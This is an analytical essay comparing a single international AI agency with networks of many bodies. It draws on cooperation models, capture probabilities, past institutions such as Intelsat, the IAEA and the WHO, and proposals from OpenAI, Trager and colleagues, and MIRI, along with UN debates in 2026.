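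Some players contribute, some do not, and others contribute and also pay a tax to support an institution that fines players who do not contribute. The fine is ten times the tax. A global institution needs support from 25 of the 100 players and can then fine players in every group. A local institution needs support from only one member of its group but can fine only players in that group. Over time, players tend to copy those who are doing better, and occasionally they switch strategies at random.

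The table shows the average share of groups that reached their goal:

| Chance of disaster if a group fails | One global institution | Local institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

When the risk is high, most groups succeed even without an institution, because players contribute to protect themselves. When the risk is low, the global institution keeps collapsing. Once nearly everyone contributes, the institution has almost nobody to fine, so players who contribute but don't pay the tax do slightly better than its supporters, and others copy them. Support eventually falls below 25 players, the fines stop, and players stop contributing.

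Local institutions can operate with less support than a global one. If only ten players are willing to pay the tax, a global institution cannot operate. But a random group of four has about a 35% chance of including at least one of the ten, which is enough for a local institution. *Cooperation Dynamics of Polycentric Climate Governance* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2015) added rich and poor players and again found that many institutions were more efficient than one.

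In the model, however, each group faces its own disaster, so a group that cooperates is safe whatever the others do. This leaves out a major difficulty. With climate change, or with AI models that anyone can download, other countries' actions can still harm a country that cooperates. The institutions in the model also never fine the wrong people, and nobody can capture them.

It is therefore weak evidence that local bodies could prevent a global disaster. It is more useful for explaining why support for a central agency might fade. If an AI agency prevented accidents for ten years, its members might decide they no longer needed to pay for it.

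### Are five bodies safer than one?

Suppose that a single AI agency has a 20% chance of being captured over some period, and that five separate bodies would each have the same chance, regardless of what happens to the others. The chance that all five are captured is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The chance that at least one is captured is 1 minus the chance that all five escape capture, which is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

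We can now add a 10% chance of a common cause that captures every body at once, such as a government that funds them all or a company that supplies the tests they all use. The same event would capture the single agency too.

| What the captor needs | Separate risks only | With a 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All five bodies | 0.0003 | 0.10 |
| At least three of the five | 0.058 | 0.15 |
| Any one of the five | 0.67 | 0.71 |
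| The single agency | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The common cause makes the capture of all five about 300 times as likely. Adding another five bodies would hardly help, because the same event would capture them too. The WHO and IMF cases suggest that common causes are realistic. Several health agencies relied on the same few influenza experts, and the same governments have power in several international bodies. Bodies with different funders, experts and tests would give more protection than a larger number of similar ones.

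Five bodies are still safer than one in the first two rows and much less safe in the third. Which row applies depends on the job. The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained the difference in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). His example of a weakest-link good is a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so everyone's safety depends on that wall. In a best-shot good, only the most successful effort counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

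Scott Barrett applied similar distinctions to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). One country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but eradicating smallpox required every country to stop the disease, because an outbreak in one could spread to the rest.

Warning the public about a dangerous AI model is mostly a best-shot good. If all five bodies can inspect the model and publish what they find, a company has to silence every one of them to keep the danger secret. Noticing an honest mistake works the same way. If each body independently has a 30% chance of spotting a faulty threshold, the chance that at least one does is about 83%. They lose much of this advantage if they all use the same benchmark.

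Some decisions depend on a majority. If governments buy only models that at least three of the five bodies have approved, a company has to capture three to sell an unsafe one. The five bodies are then safer than the single agency in the table, but only if each is about as hard to capture as that agency. A technical committee that few people watch may be easier to capture. If the common cause is ignored, the five bodies lose their advantage once each has more than about a 33% chance of capture.

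If developers can go forum shopping for the most lenient regulator, keeping a dangerous model out of circulation is a weakest-link good, meaning that it fails if even one regulator is captured. Each of five regulators would need a chance of capture of only about 4% for the group to be as safe as a single agency with a 20% chance. This comparison assumes that the single agency covers every country where a developer could release the model, since a developer could otherwise go to a country outside the agency without capturing anyone.

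Separate bodies could reduce this danger by agreeing on a minimum standard and checking one another's work. Rich countries helped pay for smallpox vaccination in poorer ones because an outbreak anywhere put them at risk too. For the same reason, a country with good AI inspectors might improve its own safety more by paying for inspectors in the country with the weakest ones than by hiring more of its own.

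## Proposals for a single AI agency and the case against them

Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. The United States blocked it at the G7 the next year, and the talks moved to the OECD. Cihon and colleagues wrote their 2020 study during those talks. Some scholars had already called for an international AI organisation, and others for looser arrangements built on committees and shared standards. Nobody had yet looked to the history of other international bodies for help in choosing between the two approaches.

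The study does not defend a particular agency. A central body might cover only military AI, very capable systems or the supply of computing power, and its merits would depend on which of these it covered.

### Six considerations

Cihon and colleagues think that political power and efficiency favour a central body. A strong organisation can influence states and other organisations in ways that a discussion forum cannot. The UN's Internet Governance Forum, for example, discusses many related problems but has no mandate to negotiate agreements on them. A central body could also act on its own forecasts instead of relying on several other bodies to read them. A single body would also be cheaper. If ten bodies work on AI, each has to hire scarce machine-learning experts, and governments and campaign groups have to send people to ten sets of meetings, so those with little money stop going.

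Two arguments against a central body are that it would be slow to set up and brittle once it exists. Talks on a new technology tend to drag on when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI. Meanwhile, the leading developers set practices that everyone else has to live with. Once the body exists, the features that keep it stable may stop it from adapting. It could discredit better proposals if it fails publicly, or stand in their way if it fails quietly and survives. The number of trade organisations that achieve little but stay open suggests the second danger is real.

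Two parts of the argument about brittleness are weaker than they seem. The study claims that a system of many bodies would fail only if all of them failed at once. This is reassuring only if they would fail for different reasons, which is doubtful when they share funders, experts and tests. The study also cites corporate influence on the WHO in 2009 as a case of capture. An outside review criticised how the WHO managed possible conflicts of interest but found no evidence of such influence.

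The fourth consideration is a trade-off between breadth and depth, since an agreement can rarely have both many members and strict rules. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement left out most legal obligations so that an American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States still withdrew later. A powerful country might commit to more under separate agreements, because it could accept rules on testing weapons, for example, while refusing rules on using them.

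Forum shopping and coordination can each support arguments for or against a single agency. Campaigners frustrated with the UN talks on autonomous weapons threatened to take the issue elsewhere, as campaigners against landmines had done successfully in the 1990s. Scattered trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades. AI bodies may also find it harder to avoid overlapping, because nearly every use of advanced AI depends on the same computing power. Separate bodies for weapons, medicine and cybercrime could all try to regulate the same chips.

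Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body with a manageable task could be best, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also admit that the debate over structure may be misplaced, because if the great powers don't want limits on AI, a new agency may only give them another place to disagree.

### Has the field organised itself since 2020?

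Since fragmentation was likely to continue for a while, the study proposed monitoring whether the bodies' rules contradicted each other, whether the bodies took steps to work together, and whether they filled gaps that nobody covered. Researchers would survey experts, map the links between institutions, and use software to find contradictions in official texts. An OECD observatory or a UN coordinating board could then review the results regularly. The survey by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg maps the links between institutions, but only at one point in time, so it cannot show whether the situation is improving.

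The rules still rarely contradict each other outright, mainly because so few are binding. Governance bodies conflict more over purpose. Western-led bodies tend to stress rights and safety, while most others stress development and sovereignty. The United States and China now also sponsor rival groups.

There has been some coordination, but mostly among countries that already agreed with each other. The Canadian and French proposal became the Global Partnership on AI, which merged its work with the OECD's in 2024, removing one overlap. National safety institutes compare testing methods.

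The record on gaps is mixed. In 2020 no body regularly assessed the science of AI for all governments, but the UN panel now does. Representation has also improved. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026 had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Two years earlier, a UN advisory body had found a similar number, 118, outside all seven leading initiatives.

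The two gaps that Cihon and colleagues singled out, cyberwarfare with AI and systems that can outperform people at every task, have proved harder to fill. Governments have become better at discussing AI together but have made much less progress on controlling it. The Security Council did not meet specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI until September 2026. Two months later, participants at a Barbados summit were still asking for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

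The UN panel and Dialogue can be reviewed only in 2027 or 2028, according to Tony Oweke, who helped to secure both as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). But member states may propose other resolutions in the General Assembly at any time.

### An inspector, a certifier and a shared project

The best-known proposal for an AI agency is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers released their systems. This would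 make it stronger than the real IAEA, which cannot restrict what its members do with a reactor.

The proposed agency would deal only with risks to human survival and leave national matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country. Smaller companies and open-source projects would not need licences. This partly answers the suspicion that a leading company wants regulation to keep out competitors, because the burden would fall on OpenAI first. But much depends on who sets the threshold for needing a licence, and the proposal does not cover voting, amendment, review dates, withdrawal or funding. The three founders called for strong public oversight but said they did not yet know how to design it.

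*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes, in much more detail, an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and big data centres. The organisation would check whether a country had adopted the common standards and could enforce them. This idea comes partly from the Financial Action Task Force, which checks whether countries have the required controls on money laundering and whether those controls work.

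The organisation could not fine anyone, but its members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The United States can ban a country's airlines if its government does not meet international safety standards, and China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet those standards.

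Members could go further and make these trade bans a condition of certification. Governments usually have to choose to punish a violator, and each hopes that another will do it. Under this rule, the ban would stay in place if a government did nothing. But if one or two large markets left, others might follow and the system could collapse.

This design also addresses a problem with the inspector proposal, which is that governments with leading AI companies fear international inspectors would learn technical secrets and take them home. If only national regulators enter the laboratories, fewer secrets get out. But the organisation must then trust those regulators, and a government that wants to protect its own industry could send it flattering reports. Small countries could ask the organisation to inspect their companies directly, while countries with leading AI companies relied on their own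 regulators, so the most dangerous laboratories might face the least international scrutiny.

Two of the twelve people who wrote the proposal worked for Microsoft. This shows how hard it is to find expertise outside the industry, but doesn't discredit the proposal. The proposal describes industry capture of standards bodies as a constant concern. It cites the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic members equal shares of the vote.

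Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) starts from the idea that governments might build advanced AI together instead of policing those who do. Intelsat was the organisation through which the United States and its partners owned the first worldwide system of communications satellites. Its members paid for the satellites in proportion to their shares and earned a return from usage fees.

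In the next table, the last column gives the rules of Intelsat itself, as they stood after 1973 unless the table gives another date.

| | OpenAI's inspector | Trager and colleagues' certifier | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Not specified | Several options, including weighted votes and reserved board seats for leading AI states | Votes in proportion to investment, with a 40% limit for any member |
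| Changing the rules | Not specified | Frequent updates to standards, with a computing threshold that changes as methods improve | Ratification by two-thirds of members holding two-thirds of the investment, or by 85% of members |
| Review | Not specified | Updates in step with the technology | A temporary agreement in 1964, with talks on permanent terms due in 1969 |
| Leaving | Not specified | Possible loss of access to certified markets | Allowed, with notice |
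| Funding | Not specified | Small states can share the organisation's inspectors to save money | Members' capital and users' fees |

Intelsat's temporary agreement is its most useful feature as a model for an AI agency. In 1964 the United States had nearly all the technology, and an American company held 61% of the investment. Other countries accepted this because they knew they would renegotiate within a few years. The permanent agreement took until 1973, but it ended the American majority. The founders of an AI agency could make the same bargain if one country's lead seemed likely to shrink.

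Intelsat's record with rivals is less encouraging. The Soviet Union stayed out and started its own organisation. Members that wanted to use a separate international system had to show that it would not do Intelsat significant economic harm, which protected Intelsat from competition for years. Private competitors entered the market in the 1980s, and governments privatised the organisation in 2001. A shared AI project with the same protection might have no rival to compare itself with, and its mistakes could do more harm than overpriced telephone calls.

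### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it, so it wants to halt work towards it. Its 2025 paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the size of training runs, track advanced chips and verify how they are used, and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI.

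Members of the certifier proposed by Trager and colleagues might require a licence for training runs of more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) calculations. MIRI would ban training runs above the same threshold, which leading companies had passed years before MIRI proposed the ban.

Either threshold would become outdated if better methods reduced the computation a dangerous model needs. If that amount halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 3 × 10²² after five years to catch equally dangerous models. MIRI's proposal would restrict research partly because a ban on large training runs alone would gradually stop working.

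A halt is harder to correct than a licensing system, because regulators who license new models can see what those models do and learn whether a rule is too strict or too weak. A halt would prevent many of those models from being built, so members would have to judge from theory and weaker systems when it was safe to resume development. If MIRI is right about the danger, a halt is still worth this drawback, because nobody would survive to learn from the alternative. But the agreement would still need a way to end, and the leaders of a two-leader coalition could disagree about whether to continue the halt.

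Withdrawal is also more dangerous under a halt. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the nuclear knowledge and equipment it had acquired as a member. A country that left a halt with its chips intact could resume training at once, while other countries might need time to react. A long notice period would help only if inspectors kept control of the chips until it ended.

### Who asked for an agency in 2026?

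In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of an IAEA for AI. At the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026 he made a less specific request, asking governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by "independent and credible oversight" (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and help for countries that could not afford these measures.

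An agency could do these things, but so could a network of national institutes that accepted common methods and let outsiders check their work. Guterres wanted comparable evaluations and common terms while leaving countries free to take different approaches, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). That is closer to polycentric governance than to a central regulator. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide what "oversight" means.

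Altman's position has changed in a similar way. He told the Security Council in September 2026 that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He reportedly asked for common testing standards, rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments and experts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that he added that the standards should not lock in established companies. Standards require less of governments than an international inspector with power over releases would, and they leave companies more room to judge their own compliance.

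Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for global cooperation on standards at the same meeting. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since their first appeals for a slower pace.

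The 30 or more countries that called for compulsory testing that month came closest to asking for an agency, but they proposed only to explore one. Other leaders would rely on buyers rather than an agency. President Macron of France argued in Barbados that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration that eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders had signed. His proposal resembles the certifier's trade bans but does not include a certifier.

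Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted a "kill switch" that would let a country cut off a company's models in an emergency, and she thought it should be "a condition of the sale". This would let a small state act without anyone else's vote. Barbados could use it to shut off a faulty model that its banks had bought, but not to stop an attack from a model running elsewhere.

### The case for many bodies

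Less than a year after the OpenAI proposal, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judged that the search for a single institution had faded. It gave three reasons that together make a strong case for several bodies instead.

International AI governance has to include assessing the science, setting standards, sharing the benefits and protecting collective security. These tasks require different members and skills. A scientific panel should include every region and be independent of governments, while an agreement on military AI needs the few governments that have it. If one organisation did both, a dispute over weapons could delay a report on AI in medicine.

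Separate bodies can also choose members to suit their tasks. Some tasks need every country, some need a small group that can move quickly, and others need companies to take part. Finally, governments can begin without a treaty by agreeing on non-binding principles and later making the ones that work binding. The founders of a single agency would have to settle much of this in advance, when they know least.

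Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, add that the obstacles to a powerful new institution are political. Governments see AI as central to their rivalry, they disagree about priorities, and many existing international bodies already work badly. The article therefore recommends strengthening those bodies and the links between them. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a report for the Brookings Institution, likewise prefer a network that governments can adjust as they learn to a central hub.

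Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 study, has since written a book that avoids proposing any single institution. As Chesterman describes it, Maas values being able to experiment and learn across institutions. Maas also doubts that bans on AI techniques would work, because most techniques have good uses as well as bad ones, and would focus instead on what systems can do. On that view, it would be a mistake to write a particular technique or computing threshold into an agency's founding treaty.

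Recent politics supports the sceptics. According to Chesterman, governments that discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024 were unwilling to create or fund an ambitious new institution. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that getting the American government and its allies to value the UN's role would be "an extremely uphill task". If the United States, the leading AI country, refused to join an agency, the agency could still publish standards but could not inspect most of the important laboratories.

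Supporters of having many bodies recognize the drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment warns of gaps, duplication and rivalry, and describes cyberspace as a cautionary tale because discord among the major powers left its governance extremely fragmented. It recommends that countries negotiate shared principles from the outset. But countries that can't agree on an agency may not agree on principles either, at least not on principles precise enough to constrain them.

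Much of this case is also directed at a broader agency than anyone in the debate really wants. The OpenAI founders would leave most AI alone, and Trager and colleagues exclude military systems. There are good arguments for dividing science, standards, aid and security among different bodies, but they do not show that two or more bodies should jointly decide whether one very dangerous model may be released.

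### Speed, the weakest country and harm that nobody can repair

Supporters of an agency reply that it would be slow to create but could then act quickly, as the ozone treaty's eight-month adjustments suggest. Speed matters because AI changes quickly. If the capacity of AI agents for software tasks keeps doubling at the rate the UN panel estimated, it would double once or twice during such an adjustment, and 12 to 21 times in a period as long as the seven years before the Kyoto Protocol took effect.

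The same figures are also a reason not to wait for a new treaty. If an agency took seven years to found, it would begin work on a technology its founders had barely imagined. The argument from speed is therefore a better reason to give a fast amendment rule to whichever body already has authority than to centralise.

A better argument for a single agency is that, if a dangerous model can spread from anywhere, a common minimum standard with real penalties would help protect everyone from the least careful regulator. But an agency covers only its members, and trade bans work less well on software than on aircraft. Officials can stop a plane from an uncertified country when it lands, but anyone can download a free model without going through customs. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to adapt to software.

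The strongest reply is that trial and error, the main attraction of having many bodies, is no use if the first failure could end civilisation. Chesterman mostly doubts grand designs, but he also thinks global AI governance lacks red lines, above all against AI that people could not control or contain.

Even so, this reply doesn't justify a central regulator for all AI, because it applies only to the few models that could do such harm. A common rule for those models could also be wrong. If an agency approved a dangerous model because its single test was flawed, every member would trust the approval. Somebody outside the agency needs to be able to retest models in this area more than in any other.

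The reply's weight depends on how likely one thinks such a disaster is and whether an agency would make it less likely. People who put the chance very low will see a strong agency as a permanent burden with little benefit, while those who put it at several percent will see the political obstacles as worth trying to overcome. The history of regulating other technologies can't settle the disagreement, because none of them has yet caused a disaster of that kind.

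### A narrow agency among many bodies

One compromise is to centralise only the control of the most dangerous models and leave everything else to other bodies. Cihon and colleagues suggested something similar, a framework organisation that could add parts over time and let groups of willing countries go first. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that countries and regions should do whatever they can themselves, and that the UN should take on work that crosses borders, such as monitoring AI incidents.

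The first difficulty would be deciding which models the agency covers. If it covered only models above a computing threshold, developers would try to stay just below the threshold. If it covered any model with dangerous abilities, someone would have to test a model before knowing whether the agency had authority over it. National regulators could do a quick first test and refer doubtful models to the agency, and any other member could ask for a second opinion. American officials already assess other countries' aviation safety oversight, as does the UN's aviation agency.

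The voting rules would need as much care. If votes were proportional to computing power, the United States would have about 75% of them and could pass most decisions alone. A 40% cap on each country's votes, like Intelsat's, would prevent that, but the United States could still block any decision that required a two-thirds majority. Requiring separate majorities among countries with and without leading AI companies, modelled on the ozone treaty, would deny any single country a veto, but the United States might then refuse to join. Reserving board seats for the leading AI states, as Trager and colleagues suggest, would be a milder concession, and the seats could move to other countries as their capabilities grew.

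Sunset clauses are a common suggestion for keeping an agency flexible, and the 2020 study lists them together with periodic renegotiation. What happens on the expiry date matters more than the date. Suppose a testing rule expires every three years and members cannot agree on a new one:

| What happens then | Who gains by blocking agreement | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| No rule applies | Developers and states that want no rule | Nobody tests dangerous models |
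| The old rule continues | Those who benefit from the old rule | An outdated rule survives |
| A stricter rule, agreed in advance, takes over | Those who want the strictest rule | Safe models face long delays |
| Outside reviewers choose a temporary rule | Those who expect the reviewers to agree with them | Capture of the reviewers |

For the gravest risks, the stricter fallback looks best. In the hypothetical testing case, a state protected its companies that sell small models by refusing to negotiate. Under the stricter fallback, refusal would bring in a rule those companies liked even less. The automatic return of UN sanctions under the 2015 Iran deal worked on the same principle. The fallback must still be tolerable, because governments would probably ignore it or leave if it stopped nearly all AI development.

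Only the testing rule should expire, not the agency or its duties to publish results, report incidents and admit reviewers. Members should also not be able to extend the three years by an ordinary vote, because repeated extensions could make the rule permanent.

Outside review works only if the reviewers have different interests from the agency's members, as was true of the legislators and the medical journal that examined the WHO's handling of swine flu. An AI agency's reviewers might include legislators, scientists from the UN panel, and people from countries with no large AI industry. They would need access to the test records, including those on models the agency had approved, but not the power to change the rules. It might be enough if they could publish their findings and force the members to hold a recorded vote on them within, say, six months.

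The agency's funding needs a similar safeguard, because the largest contributor could try to stop inspections by withholding its dues. The United States once withheld its dues from the IAEA over a different dispute. An AI agency could cap each member's contribution at a fifth of the budget and keep a fifth of a year's budget in reserve. Smaller economies would then have to pay more, and some would object. A levy on licences for large training runs could raise more money, but it might make the agency reluctant to refuse a licence.

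An agency with a narrow mandate may expand over time, because staff look for new tasks and governments often assign new work to organisations that already exist. Other bodies might also defer to it, as environmental negotiators came to defer to the WTO, and its test for catastrophic risk could become the default standard for hospitals and schools. Its founding agreement could prevent unintended expansion by requiring a separate treaty for each new subject, but this would make it just as hard to expand the agency when a new danger appeared.

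None of these clauses solves the problem of who would join. Powerful states are least willing to accept limits on the most valuable and secret technology, which is also where the gravest risks lie. Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions usually need a crisis, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the UN. If so, governments may found an AI agency in a hurry after a disaster, when few will want to discuss expiry dates, so there is reason to draft the clauses beforehand.

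Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could start without the others. Trade bans by a group with large markets would give outsiders a reason to join. But the founders would write the rules and shape the board before anyone else joined. Later members could correct this if the first agreement were temporary and set a date for renegotiation after they had gained a vote.
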